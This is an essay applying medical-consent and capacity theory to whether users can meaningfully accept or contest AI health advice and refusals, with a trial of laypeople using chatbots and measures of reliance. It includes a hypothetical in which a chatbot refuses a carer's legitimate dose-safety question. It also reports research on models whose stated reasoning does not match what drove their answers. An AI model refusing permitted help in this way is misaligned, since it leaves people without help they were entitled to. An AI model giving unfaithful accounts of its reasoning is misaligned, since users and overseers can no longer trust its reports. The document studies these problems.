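# Whether users can meaningfully accept or contest AI-generated advice and refusals

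## What it means to accept or contest an AI's answer

People ask AI systems about their health, money, legal position and many smaller matters. Some answers are advice, which recommends what a person should believe or do. Some are refusals, which decline all or part of a request, either openly or by giving something else instead. Most people take the advice or drop the request, but this is weak evidence that they have meaningfully accepted the answer or could have challenged it. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have worked since the middle of the twentieth century on the similar problem of when a patient has really consented to treatment, and their work supplies most of the concepts for judging the AI case.

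The first of two invented cases concerns Marta, who is 61 and takes a tablet for high blood pressure. Her ankles have started to swell. She describes this to a chatbot, which answers that her tablet often causes swelling and suggests that she halve the dose until she can see her doctor. She halves it that evening.

Daniel looks after his father, who takes morphine for cancer pain and whose doctor has just added a sleeping tablet. Daniel asks a chatbot how much of the two together would be dangerous, because he wants to stay well below that amount. The chatbot says it can't help and gives him the number of a crisis line, so he closes the window and guesses the amount.

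To accept the advice rather than just go along with it, Marta would need to know that it rests only on her own two-line description, with no examination or medical records. She would also need to see that it could be wrong in her case, since swollen ankles can also be a sign of heart trouble. She would then need to weigh the advice against her other reasons and change the dose as her own decision. If she did all that and still halved the tablet, she accepted the advice, even if her doctor later disapproves.

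Daniel's case is odder, because nobody asked him to agree to anything. To do more than acquiesce, he would have to recognise the reply as a refusal, be able to work out the likely reason for it (his question resembles one from someone planning an overdose), and be able to judge whether that reason applied to him. He would also have to either think the refusal fair or have some practical way to get it changed.

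### Capacity: the four abilities and the legal test

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, almost all theorists agree that it includes four abilities: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice.

Understanding means grasping the facts that bear on a decision, and appreciation means believing that those facts apply to oneself. In the standard example, an elderly woman with dementia can repeat back to her surgeons that her feet are gangrenous and that they think she may die without amputation, but she does not believe this applies to her and talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. Some theorists also require that a patient can imagine how each possible future would feel. Psychologists have found that most people are bad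 at this, so most would fail such a test.

Reasoning is the ability to get from the facts to a decision, usually by weighing risks against benefits. Writers on capacity tend to leave the standard for good reasoning vague, probably because too many people would again fail a precise one. Expressing a choice is the simplest of the four abilities and matters mainly for patients who can think but cannot speak or signal.

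Clinicians assess these abilities by asking questions. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice* (Barstow, Shahan and Roberts, 2018) lists some for American family doctors, including "What are the odds that the treatment will work for you?", "What do you think will happen if you accept it?" and "Do you trust your doctor, and why?" Most of these could be put to Marta with one word changed. Appreciation is probably the ability to watch in her case. Someone who has read under every answer for a year that chatbots make mistakes can repeat the warning and still not believe that this particular answer, about her own ankles, might be wrong.

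In England and Wales, section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the test. A person is unable to make a decision if they cannot do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in making the decision, or communicate the decision. The section adds some details that are useful for AI. An explanation in simple language or with pictures is enough if the person can follow it, and they need to retain the information only for a short time. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding at all. For Marta, that means what may happen if she halves the dose, stays on the full dose, or makes no decision.

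The Act's list and the four abilities overlap but do not fully match. Some researchers treat them as the same model, arguing that "use" covers appreciation, because nobody really uses information they do not accept, and that "weigh" covers reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on this. When judging an AI user, it is safer to keep appreciation as a separate item, because the Act does not name it and an assessor could easily skip it.

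Anyone applying the Mental Capacity Act's test must first presume that the person has capacity, and whoever says otherwise must prove it on the balance of probabilities. Before concluding that someone cannot decide, others must have taken all practicable steps to help them do so.

Capacity is also specific to a decision and a time, according to the General Medical Council's guidance for UK doctors, *Circumstances that affect the decision-making process*. The same patient may be able to agree to a new tablet but not to high-risk surgery, or may be clear-headed in the morning and confused after taking a drug. Some writers would also require greater ability when the stakes are higher.

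Finally, an unwise decision does not prove that a person lacks the capacity to decide. This rule arose because doctors used to treat a patient's rejection of their recommendation as a sign that the patient could not decide, so the right to refuse did not protect patients who disagreed with their doctors.

Under that last rule, an assessor may not infer that Marta lacked capacity just because she followed a chatbot's bad advice. The assessor also can't tell whether she understood the advice from the fact that it was right.

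### Consent as an act of authorising

Consent requires more than the capacity to decide, since a patient can have that capacity without having made a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out the usual account, on which consent must also be informed and voluntary.

The most influential explanation of the gap comes from the philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) defines informed consent, in its basic sense, as an autonomous authorisation. A patient gives one if she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. Faden and Beauchamp use the word "substantial" because they reject the view that true consent demands perfect knowledge or freedom, and they think many patients do give true consent.

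Authorising separates consent from other autonomous acts. A person who authorises uses whatever right or control she has over a matter to give someone else the right to act, and she takes on some responsibility for what follows. She must also understand that she is doing this. Faden and Beauchamp contrast this with John, who assents to a treatment plan because his doctor has more or less ordered it, without calling on any authority of his own. They compare him to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal but in no way gives permission for it.

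John may have all four abilities and would pass any capacity assessment, but authorising is a separate act, and he did not perform it. Marta could be in the same position. Suppose she is quite able to question the chatbot and would pass a capacity test, but she halves the tablet because the answer sounded confident and she is in the habit of doing what the app says.

Faden and Beauchamp distinguish autonomous authorisation from effective consent, which is consent that satisfies an institution's rules. They describe a nineteen-year-old who, after long thought, agrees to give her injured twin a kidney in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but her consent is not legally effective. Conversely, a North Carolina statute treated a signed form as valid consent as long as a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the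 patient who signed it did not.

Much of what AI products collect from users looks like effective consent in this sense, such as ticked boxes, accepted terms, and clicks on permission prompts (an AI agent's requests for approval before it takes an action). Such records can be useful. Faden and Beauchamp sensibly suggest preferring the set of rules that yields more genuine authorisations, blocks fewer of them, and lets through fewer approvals that were never autonomous. But a record of approval is not enough by itself to tell whether the approval was a genuine authorisation. Patients have often failed to see a difference between the two. In an American survey that Faden and Beauchamp cite, one of the public's most popular explanations of "informed consent" was letting the doctor do whatever he sees fit, and 21 percent of respondents had no understanding of the term.

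*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, an article about clinical research, objects that the authorisation account neglects risk and benefit in setting the standard for valid consent. It also objects that the account bars people who lack substantial understanding from taking part, even when taking part would probably suit their preferences. Another essay on informed consent disputes the common view that ignorance or false belief compromises a person's autonomy.

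The complaint that the standards are too demanding seems right for small matters. Someone who asks a chatbot which herb goes with lentils can authorise the answer without substantial understanding. The complaint is weaker in Marta's case. Whether acting in ignorance suits her preferences depends on what she would prefer if she knew that swelling can come from the heart, and no one, including Marta, can tell what she would prefer until she knows this.

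### Can anyone judge the weighing without judging the values?

The rule about unwise decisions makes the "use or weigh" part of the test hard to apply. If an assessor may not consider whether the decision is a good one, it is unclear what they can consider instead.

On the orthodox view, assessors should judge a decision by how the person reached it. The decision passes if her relevant beliefs and values are consistent with each other, if she can rank her aims and revise the ranking when circumstances change, and if she picks the option that best serves those aims. A patient who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds passes easily. So does someone on long-term dialysis, with no prospect of a transplant, who finds that life unbearable and chooses to stop treatment. An assessor can find either choice terrible and still see how it follows from what the patient cares about.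 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, clinicians treat this matter as settled.

Some philosophers doubt that sound reasoning is enough to make a refusal competent. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert describe a severely depressed patient whom no other treatment has helped. She refuses electroconvulsive therapy because she dreads it, although she once had it and got better. Her refusal is consistent with her preferences, since at present she would rather die than have the treatment. Culver and Gert still think that the refusal is irrational and that she is not competent to make it. They propose asking how most reasonable people would judge the choice.

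Anorexia raises the same problem. Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed ten young women with the illness and tested them with the MacCAT-T, the most widely used instrument for assessing the four abilities. The women scored about as well as healthy people, but they told the interviewers that being thin mattered more to them than family, work or life itself. The study was very small, but later research has also found that patients with severe anorexia often count as having capacity on the usual criteria. Tan and her colleagues suggested that such values are pathological because the disorder causes them. Critics answered that doctors define anorexia partly by the desire to be thin, so saying that the disorder causes this desire explains very little. They also objected that the proposal would disqualify every patient with the diagnosis.

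The reply to Culver and Gert is that appealing to reasonable people lets the majority decide. That appeal might protect the religious refuser, because most people now recognise religious diversity, but it is unclear whether it would protect the dialysis patient, because people disagree deeply about how much suffering is too much. The reply is persuasive about values but doesn't address beliefs, about which the orthodox view has never been as neutral as it sounds. The woman with gangrene fails the test because she falsely believes her feet will heal. Someone had to judge the content of that belief to fail her, even though her reasoning from it to her refusal may have been flawless.

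A workable compromise is to ask whether the person has a reason that an outsider can recognise as relevant to the decision, even if the outsider doesn't share it. Suppose Marta says that she cannot do her job on swollen feet and would rather risk a few days of higher blood pressure. An assessor can recognise that reason and should not challenge it, even if they would have chosen differently. If she says instead that the chatbot has her medical history, which it does not, her reason is still relevant, but it includes a factual claim that anyone can check. This approach suits AI advice well because many of the beliefs that matter are about the answer itself (where it came from, what the system had access to, how often it errs), and an assessor can correct those without judging how Marta should live.

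The distinction between beliefs and values will not always hold. Hope and his colleagues argue that a patient with anorexia may say "I would rather risk death than gain weight" only because her doctor has asked for an argument, and that she held no such preference before the conversation. People asked why they followed a chatbot may well come up with reasons in the same way. A tidy reason given afterwards is therefore poor evidence that they weighed the advice at all.

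### Where the comparison with medicine strains

All of these ideas assume a patient, a clinician and a proposed treatment. An AI answer differs from that situation in several ways, some much more important than others.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine has no clinician with a duty to disclose. Medicine requires disclosure because doctors know so much more than their patients. Faden and Beauchamp hold that consent is still possible without disclosure, because autonomous authorisation depends on whether the person understands, however they came to understand. A physician who needs an operation, for example, can consent to it without being told anything. But few people who ask a chatbot about a medicine have that physician's knowledge, and Marta has to find out for herself what a doctor would have been obliged to tell her.

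She also has nobody in the room to notice that she has missed the point. Doctors are meant to notice this in ordinary conversation, but even they often miss it. In an analysis of eight studies that Barstow and colleagues cite, physicians identified only 42 percent of the patients whom a formal evaluation found to lack capacity. Barstow and colleagues advise doctors to be suspicious when a patient refuses an obviously beneficial treatment or readily agrees to something risky without discussing it. With AI advice, the sign to look for is ready agreement.

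The adviser is also not a person. This doesn't matter for the proposal itself, because on Faden and Beauchamp's account it makes no difference where or how a proposal originates, but it complicates the transfer of authority and responsibility. A surgeon who receives a patient's authorisation becomes answerable for how she uses it. When Marta halves her own tablet on advice, nobody receives any authority, so she can authorise the advice only in the sense of adopting it as her own. When an AI agent acts for a user, something does receive the authorisation, but a program cannot be answerable in the way a surgeon can. The obvious candidates are the developer, which trained the model, and the operator, which built a product on it and set its instructions, but the user may never have heard of either. Faden and Beauchamp kept the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, but allowed that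 the concept could be stretched to any substantially autonomous authorisation, such as hiring an agent or having an appliance repaired. That wider concept is the one needed for AI.

Under section 2 of the Mental Capacity Act, a person lacks capacity only if the inability to decide comes from an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain. Most users of AI systems have no such impairment. Even among healthy older adults, Barstow and colleagues estimated the prevalence of incapacity at 2.8 percent. Nearly all users would therefore have capacity under the legal test, but this doesn't establish whether they understood a given answer.

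The capacity test becomes useful again as a set of questions about one person and one answer, without a verdict on the person. In medicine, a finding of incapacity moves the decision to somebody else. But if Marta turns out to believe that the chatbot has read her records, the proper response is to tell her that it hasn't. The duty to take all practicable steps to help applies to AI advice better than anything else in the Act. It leads naturally to supported decision-making, in which others help a person decide but the decision stays hers.

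The comparison with medical consent fits an AI's refusals least well. In medicine, the patient is the one who refuses. Faden and Beauchamp define an informed refusal by the same conditions as an informed consent, except that the person declines to authorise the treatment, which then does not happen. Daniel cannot veto the chatbot's refusal. It takes effect whether he agrees with it, resents it or fails to notice it, so it makes no sense to ask whether he authorised it.

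Daniel can still understand or misunderstand the refusal, and he can judge whether the likely reason for it is good. After that, he needs contestability, the practical ability to challenge an answer and have it changed if the challenge is sound. A person who complains to a chatbot and gets the same paragraph back has expressed disagreement but has not contested the answer. Advice needs contestability too, though less urgently, since Marta can always ignore the advice, while ignoring the refusal would not get Daniel the number he wanted.

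These differences suggest an order for the tests. Understanding comes first, because people cannot weigh an answer they have misread or mistaken for something else. Weighing comes next, and it has to come before authorising because a person makes a good answer her own only if she could have rejected a bad one. Authorising applies to advice and to the actions of AI agents, but not to refusals. Contesting comes last and applies to everything, including answers the person understood and rejected.

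## How to test whether a person understands the AI's answer

Marta could repeat the chatbot's advice word for word and still misunderstand it, because the wording is only part of what she needs to grasp. There are five things to understand about a piece of AI advice:

- What the answer says. Marta should halve the tablet, not stop it, and only until she sees her doctor.
- That an AI produced it. No clinician read her message or checked the reply.
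- What information the AI lacked. Marta typed two lines, which didn't mention her other medicines or whether she gets breathless.
- How it could be wrong in her case. The swelling might come from her heart.
- What following it would involve. Her blood pressure may rise, so she may need to measure it at home and to know which symptoms should send her to a doctor sooner.

Patients rarely have to think about what information is missing when they see a doctor, because the doctor asks for it. Their answers are often central to the diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic outpatient study in which doctors used only the referral letter and the patient's history to reach the diagnosis that was later accepted in 66 of 80 cases. A chatbot may ask nothing, and then Marta has to notice for herself what she left out.

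The text of an answer also reveals little about its origin. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* describes an earlier study in which physicians rated an AI's medical answers as better and more empathetic than those of human physicians, without knowing who had written them. Research in other fields has found that people become warier of a text once they learn that an AI wrote it. People may therefore take the same words differently depending on who they believe wrote them, so an assessor has to ask them directly who they think wrote the answer.

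### Teach-back and the MacArthur tool

Teach-back is one of two well-known methods in medicine for finding out what a patient has understood. The clinician explains one or two points in plain language, then asks the patient to explain them in her own words. Clinicians usually present this as a check on their own explanation, saying something like "I want to be sure I explained that properly." If the patient gets something wrong or leaves something out, the clinician explains that point in a different way and asks again, until the patient can explain it correctly or clearly cannot. Asking "Do you understand?" doesn't test understanding, because nearly everyone says yes.

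Teach-back is quick and needs almost no training, but it tests only whether a person understood what was explained to them. If Marta taught back the chatbot's answer perfectly, she would show that she knew what it said and perhaps what following it would involve. She would not show whether she knew what information the chatbot lacked, because the answer didn't mention this.

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T) is more thorough. Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum developed it in the 1990s as a structured interview of about 15 to 20 minutes. The interviewer first takes the facts about the patient's disorder and proposed treatment from her notes. He describes the disorder, asks her to put it in her own words, and explains again anything she gets wrong. Then he asks whether she has any reason to doubt the diagnosis. He goes through the treatment and its benefits and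 risks in the same way, and asks whether she thinks it might help her. Finally, he asks which option she prefers and why, how it compares with the others, how it would affect her daily life, and what she chooses now that they have discussed it.

Each reply scores 2 if it is adequate, 1 if it is partial and 0 if it is wrong or missing. The scores feed into four separate ratings:

| Part | Maximum | What earns the points |
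|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 6 | Paraphrasing the disorder, the treatment, and its benefits and risks |
| Appreciation | 4 | Accepting that the disorder and the possible benefit apply to oneself, or doubting this for a sensible reason |
| Reasoning | 8 | Mentioning consequences, comparing options, working out effects on daily life, and choosing consistently with all this |
| Expressing a choice | 2 | Stating a clear choice |

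Grisso and Appelbaum set no pass mark and no overall total. A patient who scores full marks for understanding but none for appreciation may be unable to decide, and a total would hide this. A patient can disagree with her doctor and keep her appreciation points as long as her reason isn't delusional or wildly unrealistic. By the same rule, a user who disbelieves a chatbot for a sensible reason has still appreciated its answer.

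### A five-question sheet for chatbot advice

The understanding and appreciation parts of the MacArthur tool are easy to adapt to AI advice if the questions also cover the AI. The sheet below has one question for each thing to understand, with replies Marta might give. Nobody has validated it, so it is better for finding misunderstandings than for ruling them out.

| Question | A passing reply | A failing reply |
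|---|---|---|
| In your own words, what did the chatbot suggest? | "Take half the tablet until I see my doctor, because the tablet might be causing the swelling." | "It said those tablets are bad for me and I should come off them." |
| Who or what wrote that? | "A computer program. No doctor looked at it." | "One of their nurses, I think. She was very nice about it." |
| What information did it have about you, and what was missing? | "Only what I typed. I never mentioned my other tablets." | "It's a health app, so it'll have my records." |
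| How could it be wrong in your case? | "It could be my heart and not the tablet, and then I'd be treating the wrong thing." | "They all make mistakes. It says so at the bottom." |
| What might happen if you follow it, and if you don't? | "My blood pressure could go up, so I'll check it every morning. If I leave the dose alone, I'll probably have fat ankles until Thursday." | "My ankles will go down." |

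The failing reply to the fourth question is true, and an assessor in a hurry might accept it, but it shows no appreciation.

An assessor can use the MacArthur scoring, which gives 2 for a correct reply in the person's own words, 1 for a partial or parroted reply, and 0 for a wrong one. Adding up the points would be a mistake here too, because four perfect replies don't make up for a user's false belief that the chatbot has read her records. The assessor needs to read the conversation first to be able to tell whether her account of it is right.

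After a poor reply, the assessor should explain the point and ask again, as in teach-back, and write down both replies. The second reply shows whether Marta can understand the advice, perhaps with a helper if she has a cognitive impairment. The first is better evidence of what she understood when she halved the tablet. Even the first may overstate what she understood then, because asking people how an answer could be wrong may make them think about it for the first time.

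### What the public understood in a randomised trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model's knowledge carries over into a person's decision. They ran their trial between August and October 2024 with 1,298 adults in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they all agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

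The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as that of Britain's National Health Service. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they had to choose a course of action and name the medical conditions behind their choice. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

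Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, so it is possible to follow the information from the model to the user:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
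| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming conditions correctly were 1.76 times those of the AI users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Across all four groups, 43 percent of responses were right, compared with the 20 percent expected from blind guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

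In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out part of what the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who left out the severity, location and frequency of their pain, details that would probably have pointed to gallstones.

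In many cases, participants also read the right answer but couldn't tell it from the wrong ones beside it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct. This is barely better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

The models' answers were part of the problem. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two of the 30 transcripts, the model made a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail.

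The trial's scores depended on the models' accuracy as well as the participants' understanding. A participant who fully understood a wrong answer would still have scored zero, and this must have happened fairly often, since the models alone chose the right course of action only 56.3 percent of the time on average. The figures for identifying conditions are better evidence of understanding, because the models alone rarely failed at that. Participants were also paid £2.25 to read about an illness they didn't have. Real patients can feel their symptoms and have more reason to read carefully, but they may also be frightened, and it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

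Still, the trial gives a good reason not to infer users' understanding from the quality of the model. Models sometimes scored above 80 percent on exam-style medical questions matched to scenarios where the people using them scored below 20 percent. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients, who named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than the real people did. The simulated patients' performance on a given scenario showed no relationship to people's performance on it. A company therefore needs to test real users to find out whether they understand its chatbot.

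### Have newer models closed the gap?

The three models in the trial are now old. Andrew Bean told The Star that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do, rather than leave users to write the perfect query. According to data supplied by an OpenAI spokesperson, current ChatGPT models do this roughly six times as often as the earlier version. Follow-up questions should reduce the amount of information users leave out, but they would not obviously help someone choose between three suggested conditions.

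Direct evidence from newer trials with people is scarce. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial by researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, compared laypeople using a language model with laypeople using ordinary internet search, according to its page on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. It had 6,360 participants, according to AI Analytics' page on the same trial, which makes it much larger than the British trial. It finished in July 2025, but its results do not appear to be published yet. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compares three versions of an assistant in Google's health app that differ only in their underlying instructions. However, its participants are preparing for an appointment, where a doctor can still catch a misunderstanding.

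Other recent work tests models without users, which at least shows whether people still need to ask "How could it be wrong?" *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. The best model was right 74 percent of the time, and newer models were not better overall.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance directly to the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* is an early independent evaluation of it. According to the summary in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, the product recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. The exact rate may be unreliable, because *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured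 triage failure* (2026) argues that some of the failures measured in such tests come from how researchers pose them.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5, one of the more current systems tested, did best. All three answered many questions accurately and safely, but all three also made major safety errors. The article concludes that general-purpose models should not decide on medication changes by themselves, but Marta more or less let hers do so.

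### Can an AI check understanding?

An AI might help people who struggle to understand AI answers. The best-developed proposals concern consent to treatment and research. Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Augmenting research consent* that a language model could tailor the information to a person's questions, translate it, let them take as long as they like, and use teach-back, which means asking them to explain the information in their own words. A transcript would let others see what the model had told the person.

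Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, describe how this could work for medical treatment. The patient first talks to her physician about her goals and values, then discusses the treatment with a clinically validated AI application in her own time. The application writes a report of her questions and concerns and flags anything she seems not to have understood. The physician then reads the report, talks to her about the flagged points and confirms her consent. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson add that many patients keep quiet because they don't want to waste the doctor's time with trivial questions, and that a chatbot removes this worry.

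The evidence so far is encouraging but limited. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* (Goldschmitt, Gleim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies of digital consent and found that digital tools can improve patients' understanding of procedures, risks and alternatives. However, only eight of the studies involved AI, while the others covered tools such as videos and websites. The review concluded that AI tools did not yet seem suitable for use without medical oversight.

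One objection to using an AI explainer is that the person must then decide whether to trust the explanation. If Marta asks a second chatbot to explain the first one's advice, all five questions on the sheet apply again. Allen and colleagues reply that people don't consciously verify every memory but notice when one seems fuzzy, and that experienced users of a technology develop a similar sense of when its output needs checking.

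This is plausible for people who regularly find out that an answer was wrong. A programmer, for example, learns within minutes that the suggested code doesn't run. But Marta may never learn whether the swelling in her ankles went down because of the halved tablet, and the participants in the British trial showed little ability to spot the wrong suggestions. In the four-step proposal, the physician at the end stops the chain of explanations from going on forever. Marta would need someone such as a pharmacist in that role.

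The other objection, raised by Allen and colleagues, is that users of an AI consent tool may skim critical information, as they already do with other digital consent forms. A tool that requires an answer in the person's own words is harder to click through than one with an "I understand" button. It could still fail if it coached people to say the right phrases, or if the company behind it cared more about getting consent than about whether people understood. A drug company, for example, might build a tool that gently steers people into its trials.

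For everyday advice, it seems sensible to have the AI explain its answer and ask users to say it back in their own words, but to have a person check what users understand about the AI itself. A chatbot that wrongly implies it has seen a user's records can't be relied on to check whether that user has been misled.

### What a model's stated reasons are worth

Marta could also ask the chatbot why it suggested halving the dose. It would give a reason, probably a sensible one. But that reason may not match what led to the earlier answer, because a language model produces an explanation the way it produces any other text, by generating likely words one after another.

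In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether the reasoning a model writes out before answering mentions what influenced its answer. They gave each model a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent.

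Another Anthropic paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), examined a model's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation described the method children learn at school, carrying the one.

Both papers tested models that their developers have since replaced, on tasks quite unlike Marta's question, so their percentages are weak evidence about a current medical chatbot. But irrelevant remarks can change medical advice too. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that in the ChatGPT Health test, recommendations in borderline cases shifted substantially, mostly towards less urgent care, when friends or family had played down the symptoms. If Marta had mentioned that her sister thought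 it was nothing, the chatbot might have given less urgent advice without including that remark among its reasons.

There is still a lot she can understand. She can treat the stated reasons as claims about the world and check them there. The leaflet in the box will tell her whether her tablet causes swelling, and if it does, that supports the advice however the model arrived at it. What she can't find out by asking is whether her wording or the operator's hidden instructions tipped the balance. (The same goes for the reasons a chatbot gives for a refusal.)

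Marta can partly check the answer by starting a new conversation and asking again without mentioning her sister's opinion. According to HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, GPT-5 gave both right and wrong recommendations on 42 percent of cases when researchers entered exactly the same text several times. If the second answer differs, Marta learns that the first was unreliable, but she learns less if the answers match, because a model can repeat a mistake.

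For the fourth question on the sheet, an assessor shouldn't give full marks to someone who only repeats the chatbot's own account of its reasoning and limits. The person should also know that the reasons the chatbot gives may not be the ones that led to its answer, but doesn't need to know how language models work.

### The duty to say that it is an AI

European Union law guarantees one of the five things. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are clearly informed, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. Providers can skip the notice if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in the circumstances, and some systems used against crime are exempt. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act's requirements for AI-enabled medical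 devices take effect in August 2028, according to Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*.

A notice can satisfy this duty without mentioning what information the system lacked or how its answer might be wrong. Santangelo and colleagues would add that patients must know how to reach a qualified professional. They also point out that an accurate answer can compromise a patient's autonomy if it leaves out relevant options, and an "AI" label doesn't prevent that. The Google health app in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* went beyond a label, with on-screen warnings that no professional had reviewed the output, that it was not medical advice, and that users should call emergency services in an emergency. These warnings are useful, but every user sees the same ones, so Marta can't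 learn from them what she forgot to mention.

People may also know that they are dealing with a machine but be unable to act on that knowledge. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, make this argument about social robots, which trigger reactions that evolved for dealing with living things. Robots have got people to pour orange juice over a plant and to take a wrong turn during an evacuation. Berzuk and colleagues stress that physical robots provoke stronger reactions than characters on a screen, so the argument is weaker for chatbots, though not negligible. One of their examples is Replika, a companion chatbot whose users were so upset when the company removed its erotic conversations that the company posted suicide prevention information. In the British trial, one participant justified a medical decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident."

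If Marta answers the sheet's second question correctly, a useful follow-up is to ask what difference it makes to her that a program wrote the advice. It would be worrying if she said it made none. A better answer would be that nobody will phone her tomorrow to check on her ankles.

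## How to test whether a person weighs the advice

Marta might pass all five questions on the sheet and still halve her tablet only because a chatbot told her to. To weigh the advice, she has to treat it as one reason among others, so that she would have rejected it if it had been bad.

The fact that a person followed a chatbot's advice is weak evidence about whether they weighed it. If the chatbot is right nine times out of ten, a careful user will follow most of its answers, and so will a user who never thinks about them. The two users behave differently only when the advice is wrong, so researchers plant wrong answers among the right ones and compare how often people follow each kind.

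### How far does advice move someone?

Psychologists have long studied advice with the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, called the judge, answers a question alone, receives advice, and then gives a final answer. Researchers need the first answer to tell whether the judge followed the advice or already agreed with it.

When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

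weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a researcher asks Marta how likely it is, in percent, that her tablet is causing the swelling. She estimates 40, sees that the chatbot's estimate is 80, and revises hers to 70. Her weight of advice is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.75, because she moved three quarters of the way towards the chatbot's estimate. She would have scored 0 if she had ignored that estimate, 0.5 if she had averaged the two, and 1 if she had adopted the chatbot's.

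The formula is undefined if the advice matches the initial answer, and it can give extreme values if the two are close. If Marta had started at 78 and ended at 84, her weight of advice would be 3. Averages can also mislead, since a group average of 0.5 might come from people who all split the difference or from a group in which half copied the advice and half ignored it.

According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), people usually move only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice, even though averaging the two answers would be more accurate. A high weight of advice is therefore not a fault in itself. Marta's weight of 0.75 would improve her answer if the true figure were 85, but would be a mistake if it were 20.

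Many decisions, such as whether Marta halves the tablet, don't involve a number, so researchers count how often people switch to the adviser's answer. In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), for example, 98 people judged whether 40 claims were true. For each claim, they gave a first verdict and said how sure they were. They could then ask for advice, which they did 77 percent of the time, before giving a final verdict. Some of the advice was deliberately misleading.

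### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and not following it when it is wrong, so measuring it requires counting both. For example, suppose three hypothetical users each disagree with a chatbot on 40 yes-or-no questions, and the chatbot is right on 20 and wrong on 20.

| | Switched when the advice was right | Switched when the advice was wrong | Difference | Right in the end |
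|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 5 points | 21 of 40 |
| Tom | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 65 points | 33 of 40 |
| Priya | 6 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 5 points | 21 of 40 |

Tom relies on the chatbot fairly appropriately. Nadia accepts almost all of its advice and Priya rejects almost all of it, but they get the same number of answers right. A tester who looked only at final accuracy would not know that they need opposite kinds of help.

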